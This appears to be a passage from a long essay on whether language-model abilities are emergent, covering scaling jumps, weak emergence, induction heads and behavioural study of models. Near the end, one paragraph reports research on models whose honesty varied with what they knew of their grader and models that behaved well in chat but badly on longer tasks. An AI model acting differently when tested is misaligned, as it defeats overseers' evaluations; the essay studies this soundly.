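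One of Wei and colleagues' cases is a problem for anyone who tries to predict a model's abilities from its training code. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the next-token objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model of similar size that could use the words after a gap as well as those before it. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, later beat chance on the test without such a change. GPT-3's developers knew its code and objective as well as anyone, but they suspected a limit that a larger model of the same general kind did not have.

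Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the jumps come mainly from the way researchers score answers. Many tests give credit only if every token is correct. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer has ten tokens, then

exact-match accuracy ≈ p^10

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
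|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 70% | 3% | 3 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |

The model improves by the same amount from each row to the next, and the number of wrong tokens falls evenly, but the exact-match score stays near zero for three rows and then rises sharply. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, so it will seem to lack the ability. The formula assumes that token errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, but the formula produces curves that resemble the published ones.

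They tested the idea on models from the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance on four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication improved smoothly with model size. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under either exact match or a rule that gave full credit on a multiple-choice question if the right option had the highest probability. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, Schaeffer calls such measures "very harsh judges". The researchers also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image networks by applying similarly harsh measures.

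This explains how steady improvement can produce a jump, but the jump can still matter to a user. A model that answers 1,412 when the sum is 9,412 has only one digit wrong, yet it is off by 8,000. Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact match might hide gradual gains, and found that the loss on six tasks improved while the scores were still near chance. They said this could not be used to predict the size at which the scores would rise.

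Later experiments found jumps that a smoother measure did not remove. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion weights on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of their 12 tests, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematical word problems in the two languages, models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, equivalent to guessing among nine tokens. This threshold was the same for large and small models. On the exam questions, the threshold remained when the researchers measured the probability that a model gave to the right answer.

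Du and colleagues therefore propose defining emergent abilities by loss instead of size. This fits with how a 13-billion-weight model from Meta, trained on more and better-filtered text, beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on one of the exam tests. But nobody has derived a loss threshold from a training program. Du and colleagues found theirs, 2.2, by training models past it, and it is specific to their text and how they divided it into tokens.

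Chance also affects when a jump appears. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that successful runs score 90% and failed runs 10%, and that the chance of success is 20%, 50% and 80% at three increasing sizes. The average score then rises evenly from 26% to 50% to 74%. A researcher who trains one model at each size, as is usual, will see only scores of 10% or 90%, and will probably report that the ability appeared suddenly. In the real experiment, the most common score jumped at a certain size while the probability of success rose gradually. Highly successful runs also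 had a true minimum size of three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so harsh scoring did not create them. The researchers found a similar split in a language model with half a billion weights. They made 80 copies of the model, randomly reset the final layers of each, and trained them on a mixture of news and exam questions. With 10% exam questions in the mixture, some copies never learned the multiple-choice format and scored near 0%, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. The copies' loss on the training text showed no such split. Two models can apparently have similar loss but differ in a particular ability, which qualifies Du and colleagues' finding that models with equal loss perform equally well.

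Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked for the cause inside the network in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026). They examined models of five small sizes, with ten seeds per size, on tasks such as continuing a sequence that had appeared earlier in the prompt. Every model of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did. In the models that learned, the probability of the right token stayed low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next, at a different point in training for each seed.

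At the same moment, several attention heads developed patterns that the task needs, such as attending to the previous token. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads into the checkpoint from just before the leap, the earlier model gained most of the improvement. In this case, both the score and something inside the network had changed abruptly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested, and the experiments suggest that it varies from one ability to another.

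### Abilities nobody trained for

GPT-3 can learn from examples in a prompt, and some researchers called this ability emergent because the developers had not specifically trained the model for it. Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, point out that "emergent" could mean here either that the training data contained nothing that could have taught the ability, or only that the developers didn't know what the data contained.

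If "emergent" means only that the developers didn't know what was in the training data, Rogers and Luccioni write, then training a language model is a "very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web". Their example is ChatGPT, which could produce plausible, though often illegal, chess moves. This is unsurprising, because the web has many records of chess games.

An ability with no basis in the data would be more remarkable, but it is very hard to establish. Researchers would have to search the training text for anything that could have taught the ability, and companies rarely publish that text. Even for open data, Rogers and Luccioni knew of no good method for finding relevant passages beyond exact matches. Writing new test questions does not solve the problem, because a new question may closely resemble an old one. In *A sanity check on emergent properties*, the summary of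 a talk, Rogers concludes that nobody has established that models have abilities that go beyond their training data.

Some later evidence weakens this doubt. When given examples in the prompt, talkie could write simple Python functions, although its training text was meant to end before 1931. The mathematical problem that an OpenAI model solved in May 2026 had no published solution. Models can therefore produce answers that their training data did not contain. But both models could build on related material, so neither case shows an ability with no basis in the data.

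Even if Rogers is right, that does not support the code-only view, because an ability that a model learned from chess records is not in its training code.

### The Game of Life

In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau defines a kind of emergence meant for scientific use. A large-scale property is weakly emergent if it follows from the rules that govern the system's parts, together with outside conditions such as the starting state, but can be derived only by simulating the system step by step. This definition is more modest than some older accounts, which held that an emergent property has causal powers that do not come from the system's parts. Bedau calls that idea "uncomfortably like magic."

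Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each alive or dead, and every cell has eight neighbours. At each step, all the cells change at once according to two rules:

- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.
- A living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies.

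Some patterns are easy to predict, such as three living cells in a row on an otherwise dead grid. Each end cell has one living neighbour, so it dies. The middle cell has two and survives. The cells directly above and below the middle one each have three living neighbours, so they come alive, and the row becomes a column. By the same reasoning, the column turns back into a row at the next step. We can therefore predict that the pattern will be a row after a million steps without working through them.

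Another pattern, the R pentomino, starts with five connected living cells. It spreads irregularly and produces gliders, which are groups of five cells that travel diagonally across the grid. An undisturbed glider keeps moving forever, so the R pentomino would grow without limit if it kept producing them. Instead, it settles down after 1,103 steps. The two rules contain no hidden information, but as far as anyone knows, even a person who has mastered them has to run the game to learn this.

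Bedau does not attribute this to human limitations, since even a being that could calculate at any speed would have to go through the steps. There is a proof that no method can determine for every starting pattern in the game whether it will ever settle down. It relies on the fact that people can arrange gliders and other patterns into a working computer, and no method can determine for every computer program whether it will ever stop. Bedau concedes that there is no proof that a particular pattern, such as the R pentomino, lacks a shortcut, and the evidence is that nobody has found one.

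### Whether a trained model is weakly emergent

Training fits Bedau's definition well. The rules are the architecture and the procedure that updates the weights. The outside conditions are the starting weights and the sequence of data, and the definition also allows for accidental events, such as rounding differences between chips. The training run is the simulation. Havlík makes the same comparison but prefers "realisation", since a training run actually makes a model rather than imitating the process. Finding out how the finished model behaves then usually requires running it as well, on a range of prompts.

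The answer depends on the behaviour, however. McCoy and colleagues used the next-token objective and facts about ordinary text to predict that GPT-4 would decode probable sentences better than improbable ones. They did not need to train a model to predict this, so the tendency is not weakly emergent in Bedau's strict sense. Nobody has a comparable way to predict which of the 100 copies of BERT would rely on a shortcut, or which of Zhong's 60 models would generate declarations of love for the universe.

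A weakly emergent property can still be predictable from experience. An observer can run the Game of Life from many random starting patterns, estimate how often gliders appear early on, and use that frequency to predict new cases. Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, found that simple large-scale models of the game predicted its behaviour well once he had fitted them to simulations, while a model built from the rules for individual cells failed. Scaling laws similarly let a developer predict the loss of a large model without training it, but only because researchers have already trained many smaller ones.

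Some philosophers think Bedau's definition admits too much. Even a knife's ability to slice bread might qualify, since deriving it from the motion of molecules could require a simulation. Bedau accepts that weak emergence is common and replies that scientists have to pick out the interesting cases. Calling a language model weakly emergent therefore gives it no special status.

Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, also requires the large-scale states to be compressible, meaning that a shorter description can capture them. This would exclude a process whose output looks like noise at every scale. *Setting the Demons Loose* challenges the link between simulation and unpredictability, arguing that a system can be computationally irreducible without being unpredictable or emergent. A system is computationally irreducible if no calculation reaches its exact state faster than running it,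 but a forecast may need much less than the exact state. For example, we can predict that a language model will finish the phrase "once upon a" with "time" without knowing every weight.

### Simpler descriptions of larger systems

Berenstain's requirement brings weak emergence closer to the sense that physicists often use. Physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different" gave that sense its slogan. Anderson wrote that "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear" (quoted in Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, 2025) and that understanding them takes research of its own. Wei and colleagues also trace their definition to this essay. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across the sciences, notes that the Wei paper has more than 5,500 citations, so many people now know Anderson's idea mainly through graphs of test scores.

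Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, think an important part of Anderson's idea has been lost. They explain the idea with the example of a fluid. A molecular description has to track the position and momentum of every molecule. Fluid dynamics replaces those details with a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure, and still predicts how the fluid will flow. This replacement is called coarse-graining. On their account, emergence requires at least a coarse-grained description that keeps its predictive power without the details, and it does not have to be sudden.

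They list five conditions and say that the term typically applies when at least some of them hold:

| Condition | Meaning | Their assessment for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding parts produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description | A syntactic structure that formed as the loss dropped is a candidate |
| Criticality | The system changes rapidly, as when water freezes, and its new state needs a new description | Jumps in test scores do not show that the network has reorganised |
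| Compression | The system forms a compact internal model and uses it | A network trained on moves in the board game Othello represented the board, though perhaps only through many rules of thumb |
| Novel bases | The system finds a small set of building blocks that can encode what it has learned | Researchers know little about this |
| Generalisation | What the system learns on one task helps it succeed at different ones | There is some evidence, but several claimed abilities proved fragile |

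Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two ways complexity can arise. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple, nearly identical parts produce complex behaviour by interacting. Quartz, for example, generates a voltage under pressure because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms are bonded, and nobody designed or trained the atoms to do this. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the system takes in large amounts of structured information from a complex environment, as brains, economies and language models do.

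Claims of knowledge-in emergence need more evidence, because training adjusts every weight individually and could have programmed the behaviour in. A program that works only once its last component is added will also improve abruptly, and nobody would call that emergence. Krakauer and colleagues therefore want researchers to look inside the network and identify the coarse-grained variables it uses. They complain that, by this standard, most of what people call emergent in language models has little to do with any technical sense of the word, and that "learning" or "compression" would describe it adequately.

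Nanda and colleagues' account of how a tiny network does clock arithmetic by rotation seems to meet the standard, because it explains the network's answers while leaving out most of its detail. But that network has only one task, and no one has found an equally complete description of a commercial model.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. They reserve "intelligence" for solving a wide range of problems with a few compact ideas that the solver can adapt, and they regard it as unproven in language models. A pocket calculator has many capabilities but is not intelligent in this sense. Because the distinction concerns how a system solves problems, showing that a language model can solve more of them would not settle whether it is intelligent.

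Their complaint does little to support the code-only view, since the complexity of knowledge-in systems comes largely from what they have taken in.

### Havlík's defence of the word

Havlík argues the opposite, that the abilities of language models are emergent regardless of the metric, model size or form of the prompt. In Havlík's view, definitions based on sudden jumps describe only the surface. If companies had built only very large models, nobody would have seen small ones fail, and no ability would have met the definition used by Wei and colleagues. The abilities would still have arisen in the same way, from interactions among a great many simple units.

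Havlík's main evidence is that networks are nonlinear and extremely sensitive to small changes. In one experiment Havlík cites, changing one starting weight by a ten-billionth could affect the result as much as replacing all the starting weights with new random ones. Havlík concludes from this that no analysis of individual units could reveal what the whole network will be able to do.

That conclusion is too strong. This kind of sensitivity makes the exact weights unpredictable, but *PolyPythias* found that many behaviours hardly vary from seed to seed. Nanda and colleagues also studied the weights and activity of a trained network and worked out how it added. Havlík could fairly answer that nobody has done this for a whole language model, but that is a practical limit and might not last.

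Part of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. Havlík relies mainly on Bedau's sense, in which a system's behavior is emergent if people have to run the system to find out what it will do. Krakauer and colleagues also require a simpler description of the system that works. Rogers and Luccioni, whose position is in between, agree that language models are emergent in the broad sense used in the philosophy of science, since nobody can yet explain what a model encodes by pointing to its weights. But they add that the same is true of a small network that sorts reviews into positive and negative.

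### Which sense the argument needs

If "code" means the training program and objective alone, the code-only view fails because the same program produces different models from different data. The case against the view depends on weak emergence only when a defender widens "code" to include the data and the seed, and even then it needs only a practical version of weak emergence. A critic can grant that these inputs determine the weights, apart from hardware noise, and still argue that a person who has all of them can't know how the model will behave without training it and trying it out.

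This argument requires only that nobody currently has a shortcut for most behaviours, not a proof that shortcuts are impossible. If, for example, researchers found a way to determine a model's honesty directly from its code and data, the wide form of the code-only view would become correct about honesty.

Abilities don't have to appear suddenly to count as emergent. Even if Schaeffer and colleagues were right about every case and all abilities improved smoothly with size, researchers would still have to train some models to find out how fast each ability improves and where it starts.

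Weak emergence by itself implies only that someone has to run the model to find out what it does. People who want to study trained models in their own right also need high-level descriptions of the kind that Krakauer and colleagues ask for. If no such description existed, researchers could do little more than record a model's answers to one prompt after another, with no basis for predicting the next one.

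## Studying a model through its behaviour

Researchers can look for a high-level description of a model in what it writes. Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer argue in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2023) that researchers have more and more tests of how well language models perform but few explanations of what the models do to perform well. They want researchers to establish what models do before asking how and why. A journal version came out in June 2025.

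### The Newformer

Holtzman and colleagues begin with an imaginary model called the Newformer. An industry laboratory releases it, and it beats every transformer on the vast majority of tests. Its architecture is completely different, with no attention and some components that gradient descent cannot train. Its training data are public, but training the model cost so much that no laboratory, including the one that made it, can afford to do it again. Smaller versions do not have the same abilities.

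These conditions rule out most of the usual ways to learn about a model from its training. Nobody can repeat the run with new seeds, as van der Wal and colleagues did, or with different data, as Chan and colleagues did. Nobody can extrapolate from smaller models either, and tools for examining attention don't apply because the Newformer has no attention. Someone could read all of its training code and still not know what the model does.

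Researchers can compare a language model's behaviour with that of older models. For example, they can ask whether it repeats phrases more often than its training text does, how many examples it needs in a prompt before it performs a new task well, and whether it copies stretches of a passage when paraphrasing it. Answering these questions requires only inputs and outputs, so researchers can ask them about any model that produces text.

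A milder version of this situation has already happened. Researchers had methods for visualising the gates that control what some recurrent networks keep in memory. These methods did not work on transformers, which have no such gates, and researchers moved on without fully explaining how the older models worked.

Holtzman and colleagues argue that even if every company released all its models tomorrow, researchers would still struggle to explain how ChatGPT writes a short story, because nobody can say what an explanation of story-writing should look like, even when the writer is a person.

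### What a test score leaves out

Holtzman and colleagues compare using test scores to understand a model to trying to work out how a bicycle's gears are built from data about its performance, which would not be enough. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT that scored nearly the same on the standard test, although some relied on a shortcut far more than others.

A test can also reward the wrong behaviour. Image-captioning systems have earned higher scores by mentioning objects that were not in the picture, because this made their captions more like the human ones used for comparison. And a test covers only what its designers thought of. People discovered by reading GPT-2's output that it would summarise an article if they put "TL;DR" (short for "too long; didn't read") after it, which no score on an existing test could have revealed.

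Once researchers have named a behaviour, they can build many tests from it. Suppose they notice that a new model can hide a word in its answers. They can ask it to do this in tasks they already use, such as writing poems or computer programs, and see where it fails.

Reading the training data cannot replace reading a model's output, because a model's behaviour does not always follow patterns in the data. Some behaviours, like the response to "TL;DR", do match a pattern in the training text. But several large translation models gave a high probability to an empty translation, which has no obvious source there. Patterns in the training text can also be missing from the output. Models in 2023, for example, could not yet match the consistency of long stories in that text.

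### Measuring what a rule tells us

Holtzman and colleagues define a behaviour formally as a rule that takes an input and predicts some feature of the output, such as whether the model will get stuck repeating itself. The rule is useful to the extent that it reduces uncertainty about the output:

information = H(output) − H(output | prediction)

H is the entropy, the average number of bits needed to describe something when its probabilities are known. The first term measures the uncertainty before the prediction, and the second measures what remains after it.

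Suppose a model falls into repetition half the time. Before any prediction, finding out whether it will do so is worth 1 bit, like the result of a fair coin toss. Now suppose a rule predicts this correctly 90% of the time and is equally likely to be wrong either way. The remaining uncertainty is

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.47 bits

The rule therefore supplies about 0.53 of the 1 bit. It would supply only 0.19 bits if it were right 75% of the time, and 0.92 if it were right 99% of the time. Holtzman and colleagues' measure covers the whole output, not just whether it repeats, so 0.53 bits is a minimum. A prediction of repetition might also give a clue about other features, such as the length of the text.

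Accuracy alone can mislead. If the model repeated itself in only 1% of its outputs, a rule that always predicted "no repetition" would be right 99% of the time but would give no information, because its prediction never changes.

The result also depends on which inputs the researchers use. A rule that works for news articles may be useless for computer code. Holtzman and colleagues use "mechanistic distribution" for the case where every possible input is equally likely. Most such inputs are gibberish, so a rule that still predicted the model's behaviour well would come close to a full account of how the model works.

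For a model that always gives the same output for the same input, the most informative rule of all is a copy of the model. It predicts everything and explains nothing. Trott (2023), in *In cautious defense of LLM-ology*, makes a similar point about the weights, comparing them to a map that reproduces its territory atom by atom. Holtzman and colleagues therefore look for a rule that minimises

length of the rule + α × H(output | prediction)

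This has the same form as the sum that Finzi and colleagues use to define epiplexity, in which α is the weight on the remaining uncertainty. If α is the number of outputs to be described, a rule that takes 1,000 bits to write down and saves 0.53 bits per output shortens the total description after about 1,900 outputs.

The training code, data and seed also form a complete description, but an extremely long one. A short rule about repetition covers far less but is much easier to use. Holtzman and colleagues offer their formula as a working definition, and their argument depends little on it. This is sensible, because estimating the entropy of whole texts is hard.

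### Discovered or designed

Holtzman and colleagues follow Newman (2011) in defining a complex system as one with many interacting parts whose collective behaviour is "more than the sum of their individual behaviors". They call a behaviour of the whole system emergent if it is hard to predict from the parts, which is a looser test than Bedau's. Researchers know exactly how each unit in a language model turns its inputs into an output, but they cannot tell from this what the network as a whole will do.

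They also claim that emergent behaviours in language models are "discovered, not designed". Engineers have built several architectures to make use of very long texts, but later tests suggested that the models often ignored the distant parts. Conversely, BERT turned out to store many facts that people could look up by querying it, although nobody had trained it for that task.

Their main example is copying, in which a model reproduces something from earlier in its input. To summarize an article about an unfamiliar person, for instance, a model has to copy the person's name. In 2017, See and colleagues added a special mechanism for this to a recurrent network. The transformer's designers added no such mechanism, but trained transformers turned out to copy anyway. The designers had let each position in a text draw directly on every earlier one, partly to make training efficient on parallel hardware.

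*Character-Level Language Modeling with Deeper Self-Attention* (Al-Rfou, Choe and colleagues, 2018) showed that a 64-layer transformer, which predicted text one character at a time, could copy an invented name from earlier in a passage. The researchers took a passage about Mary, Queen of Scots, and replaced "elizabeth" with "zjakdmu bmijwxn", which appeared again 434 characters later. The model failed to predict the first "z" of the second appearance, but given that letter, it correctly predicted the rest of the word. It ranked the "b" of the surname second among possible next characters, then predicted the remaining letters. When the earlier text contained "elizabeth" instead, the model could not predict the invented name, so it must have been copying.

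The discovery was less surprising than Holtzman and colleagues suggest. Al-Rfou and colleagues wrote that they expected attention to make copying easy, and they designed the experiment to check. Reasoning from the architecture had given them a good hypothesis, which counts in favour of reading the code, but they still had to test a trained model to find out whether the hypothesis was true.

### From copying to induction heads

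Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, looked for the parts of a network that copy. They studied transformers with one or two layers, made only of attention heads. In the one-layer models, they combined the weights into two tables for each head. One table shows which earlier tokens the head attends to, and the other shows how attending to a token changes the probability of every next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

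If a head copies, then attending to a token should make that same token more probable. Elhage and colleagues looked for this with eigenvalues. An eigenvector v of a table M is a combination of tokens that M only rescales:

M v = λ v

When the eigenvalue λ is positive, the tokens in that combination tend to raise their own group's probability. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying. The measure is imperfect, since a table can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the probability of some tokens it should copy, but inspecting the weights by hand led to the same conclusion.

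A two-layer model can use a more powerful method, which continues sequences that appeared earlier in the text. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a head in the first layer marks each token with the one before it, so "sat" carries the information that it followed "cat". At the second "cat", a head in the second layer uses this information to attend to "sat" and make it more probable as the next token. Elhage and colleagues call the second head an induction head. It works for any pair of tokens, including ones that never appeared together in training. According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), one layer is not enough because "sat" and the second "cat" share no information at the start. Ordinary heads learn the method during standard training, without anyone building it in.

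Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then proposed, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They examined 34 transformers during training. Induction heads formed early, in a short period marked by a bump in the loss, and the models became much better at using context in the same period. When they changed the architecture in a way that moved the bump, the improvement moved with it. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. The evidence for large models was mostly correlational, and they described it as preliminary.

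Later work justified their caution. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion weights. A function-vector head carries a compact summary of a task. If a prompt contains pairs of opposites such as "hot" and "cold", the summary would represent something like "give the opposite". Researchers can insert this summary into another run and get the model to do the task without good examples.

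Yin and Steinhardt tested the models on tasks with ten examples in the prompt. When they disabled induction heads but spared the strongest function-vector heads, models with more than a billion weights did about as well as they did with random heads disabled. Disabling function-vector heads lowered performance much more.

The conflict arose largely because the groups measured in-context learning differently. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, in models with more than 345 million weights, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads. Researchers had been using "in-context learning" for two different behaviours with partly different mechanisms. This supports Holtzman and colleagues' demand for precise descriptions of behaviour, because a vague description can lead researchers to the wrong part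 of the network.

Engineers have since returned to building copying in. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, found that about 60% of the tokens in a popular collection of training text had already appeared earlier in the same stretch of about 4,000 tokens. They added a component that points to an earlier token and copies it. Leaving out some details, the model's prediction is then

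p = (1 − λ) × ordinary prediction + λ × copying prediction

Here λ is the weight the model gives to copying, learned with the usual next-token loss. Suppose the ordinary prediction gives a rare name a probability of 0.1, the copying prediction gives it 0.9, and λ is 0.6. The combined probability is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.58.

Models with the new component predicted text better at every size tested and relied on fewer induction heads. In one test, models had to find a seven-digit number hidden in filler text. With the component, a model whose ordinary layers could look back only 256 tokens improved from 14.3% to 99.4%. Architecture has a large effect on copying, but the concept of copying was equally useful for describing the old and new models, even though they copy differently.

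The case shows how far someone could have got with the training code at each step:

| Finding | What the code could suggest | What the code could not show |
|---|---|---|
| A transformer copies an invented name (Al-Rfou and colleagues) | Attention should make copying easy to learn | Whether the trained model copies |
| 10 of 12 heads copy (Elhage and colleagues) | The model has 12 heads of the same form | What each head learns to do |
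| Induction heads form early in training (Olsson and colleagues) | Two layers would make such a method possible | Whether and when training finds it |
| Function-vector heads matter most for tasks with examples (Yin and Steinhardt) | Heads in later layers can build on earlier ones | How heads divide the work, and how this changes with size |
| Built-in copying reduces reliance on induction heads (Godey and Artzi) | The model has a direct way to copy | How often the model uses it |

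A model's behaviour also depends on its training data. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) compares two small models on the opening of a Harry Potter book. The model whose training data included 10% repeated text was mostly much worse at predicting names that had already appeared, which such models do by copying.

Holtzman and colleagues describe this history as moving from behaviour to mechanism, but work on mechanism also influenced the study of behaviour. Elhage and colleagues found copying heads by inspecting weights, which also revealed an odd kind of error. If one head in a one-layer model makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more probable, it must do the same for "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Someone reading only the model's output might have seen such phrases without realising they had a common cause.

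### Questions from biology and cognitive science

The idea of studying machines as biologists study animals is older than ChatGPT. In 2019 Iyad Rahwan and 22 colleagues from fields such as robotics, economics and evolutionary biology called for a new science of "machine behavior". Quanta Magazine's *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) traces its framework to the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, who asked four questions about animal behaviour. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 1*, a page from the research centre that Rahwan directs, adapts them to machines. Copying can serve as an example:

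| Question | For a machine | For copying in transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | What produces the behaviour? | Copying heads and induction heads |
| Development | How does information from the environment shape it? | Heads learn to copy from text full of repetition |
| Function | What effects make such machines more or less common? | Copying helps with useful tasks such as summarising |
| Evolution | Which past conditions and human decisions still influence it? | Engineers wanted a design that suited parallel hardware |

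Training code helps answer the questions about development and evolution, because it contains the learning procedure and reflects earlier design decisions. It helps little with those about mechanism or function. Rahwan's field is broader than Holtzman and colleagues' project because it also covers how people respond to machines and what happens when the two interact.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) takes its framework from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels at which people can explain an information-processing system. The computational level describes the problem and its ideal solution. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses. The implementation level describes what physically carries them out. For the network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add on a clock, the problem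 is modular addition, the algorithm is rotation around circles, and the implementation is particular weights and units.

The training code specifies the objective, which belongs to Marr's computational level, and the layout of the network, which belongs to the implementation level. The algorithm that training finds belongs to the level between these, and the code does not state it. Marr's scheme therefore fairly describes what the code-only view gets right and what it leaves out. Ku and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks blur the boundaries between levels, and that some researchers doubt whether every behaviour can be explained by its function.

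At the computational level, researchers can compare a model's behaviour with an ideal. For example, the probabilities that an event will and will not happen should add up to 1, but GPT-4's estimates systematically broke rules like this in ways that resembled human mistakes. At the algorithmic level, researchers can infer a model's method from its errors. Models that process images can easily find an object with a unique feature, but do worse when they have to find a combination of features among many similar objects. When they describe several objects at once, they sometimes attach one object's colour to another's shape. People make the same mistakes when they have to take in many objects together, so Ku and colleagues suggest that the models also process the objects in parallel.

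University courses on language models now include the study of their behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook for a graduate course, devotes one of its seven parts to behaviour and cognition.

### Where behavioural evidence can mislead

The wording of a prompt can change the result of a test. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what a person or system does on a particular occasion. Ku and colleagues report that language models chose between gambles almost perfectly rationally when they wrote out their reasoning, but that when they didn't, their choices were noisy and they sometimes ignored the probabilities. In Luo and colleagues' 2026 tests, modern models were less accurate on everyday questions when these were put into older English. Trott warns that a screenshot of one conversation can be interesting but will almost never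 settle whether a model has an ability.

Direct and indirect questions can also give different pictures of a model's character. When asked whether women are bad at management, GPT-4 advised against stereotypes. But when asked to match names to words, it often linked "Julia" with "home" and "wedding" and "Ben" with "office" and "salary". Ku and colleagues interpret the word test as uncovering hidden associations. A more cautious reading is that GPT-4 behaved differently under different conditions, and a good description would include both behaviours.

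Unlike biologists, researchers studying a language model can save it exactly, run it again, and change one word of the prompt at a time. They can also alter a copy of the network and keep the original intact, which nobody can do with an animal's brain. For these reasons, Holtzman and colleagues call generative models the easiest complex systems to study. But most of these advantages disappear when a company provides access to a model without releasing the weights, because the company can change the model without telling anyone.

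A model can also give human-like answers for different reasons than people do. GPT-3 rated musical notes an octave apart as more similar than some notes that were closer together, as people do. People's judgements draw on hearing, but GPT-3 learned only from text, so its ratings must have had a different origin. A model's claims to have feelings also need careful interpretation. Many of the models that Zhong trained in 2026 answered "yes" to almost anything, which a researcher who asked only about feelings would have missed.

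An article in Asterisk on the study of animal minds shows that excessive caution can also cause mistakes. In the 1880s the naturalist George Romanes wrote of scorpions attempting suicide. Behaviourists later reacted to such claims by refusing to discuss mental states at all, and their simple experiments with levers missed much of what animals can do. Gibbons, for example, seemed unable to use tools until researchers hung the tools from a branch. Their hands are poorly suited to picking things up off the ground. Early language models similarly did better on word problems when the prompt included "Let's think step by step". A failed test may reflect a badly designed task, and researchers can check by changing the task.

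The same article describes Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. Investigators found that it was responding to the questioner's face and posture. Holtzman and colleagues argue that language models have no such observer effects, since a model processes the same input in the same way whatever the experimenter hopes to find. They add that experimenters can still leave clues in the input.

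That exception is serious, because a test often looks different from ordinary use. Højmark and colleagues found that how often a late version of o3 broke its promise of honesty depended on what it had learned about its grader. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model that behaved well in ordinary conversations but badly on longer tasks. Neither result proves that a model suspected it was being tested, but both show how a model could pass a test and then behave differently elsewhere. Researchers can make a test resemble real use and vary the possible clues that it is a test one at a time. They can also examine the network's internal activity, which may reveal a difference that the answers do not.

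Findings about one model may not hold for the next. The shift ciphers that GPT-4 usually got wrong in 2023, for instance, gave o3-mini little trouble in a later test of single words. Trott considers the objection that studying such short-lived tools makes no more sense than running experiments on toaster ovens. He replies that people understood the principles behind toaster ovens when they built them, whereas nobody knows how training produces the behaviours that surprise users of language models.

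General findings tend to last longer than scores. GPT-4 did better when the right answer was probable text, and so did o1, although the effect was weaker. Copying has appeared in recurrent networks, transformers and a new design by Godey and Artzi. Explanations of mechanisms can also become outdated. Induction heads and function-vector heads were about equally important for tasks with examples in the smallest model that Yin and Steinhardt studied, but not in the larger ones.

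No set of tests covers every input, and this is the hardest limit to overcome. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests chosen at random from ordinary use. Its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, because a model with that rate would pass all 1,000 tests about 5% of the time. In a million conversations, that would mean about 3,000 failures. This estimate also holds only if future inputs resemble the tests. They won't if someone is searching for a prompt that makes the model misbehave, or if the tests lack the cues that trigger misbehaviour, as in *Conditional misalignment* (2026).

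Knowing the mechanism can justify a prediction about inputs that nobody has tried. An induction head follows the same rule whatever the tokens are, so researchers have reason to expect it to complete a repeated sequence of nonsense words it has never processed. But the prediction covers only that head's contribution, and other parts of the network may push the output in a different direction.
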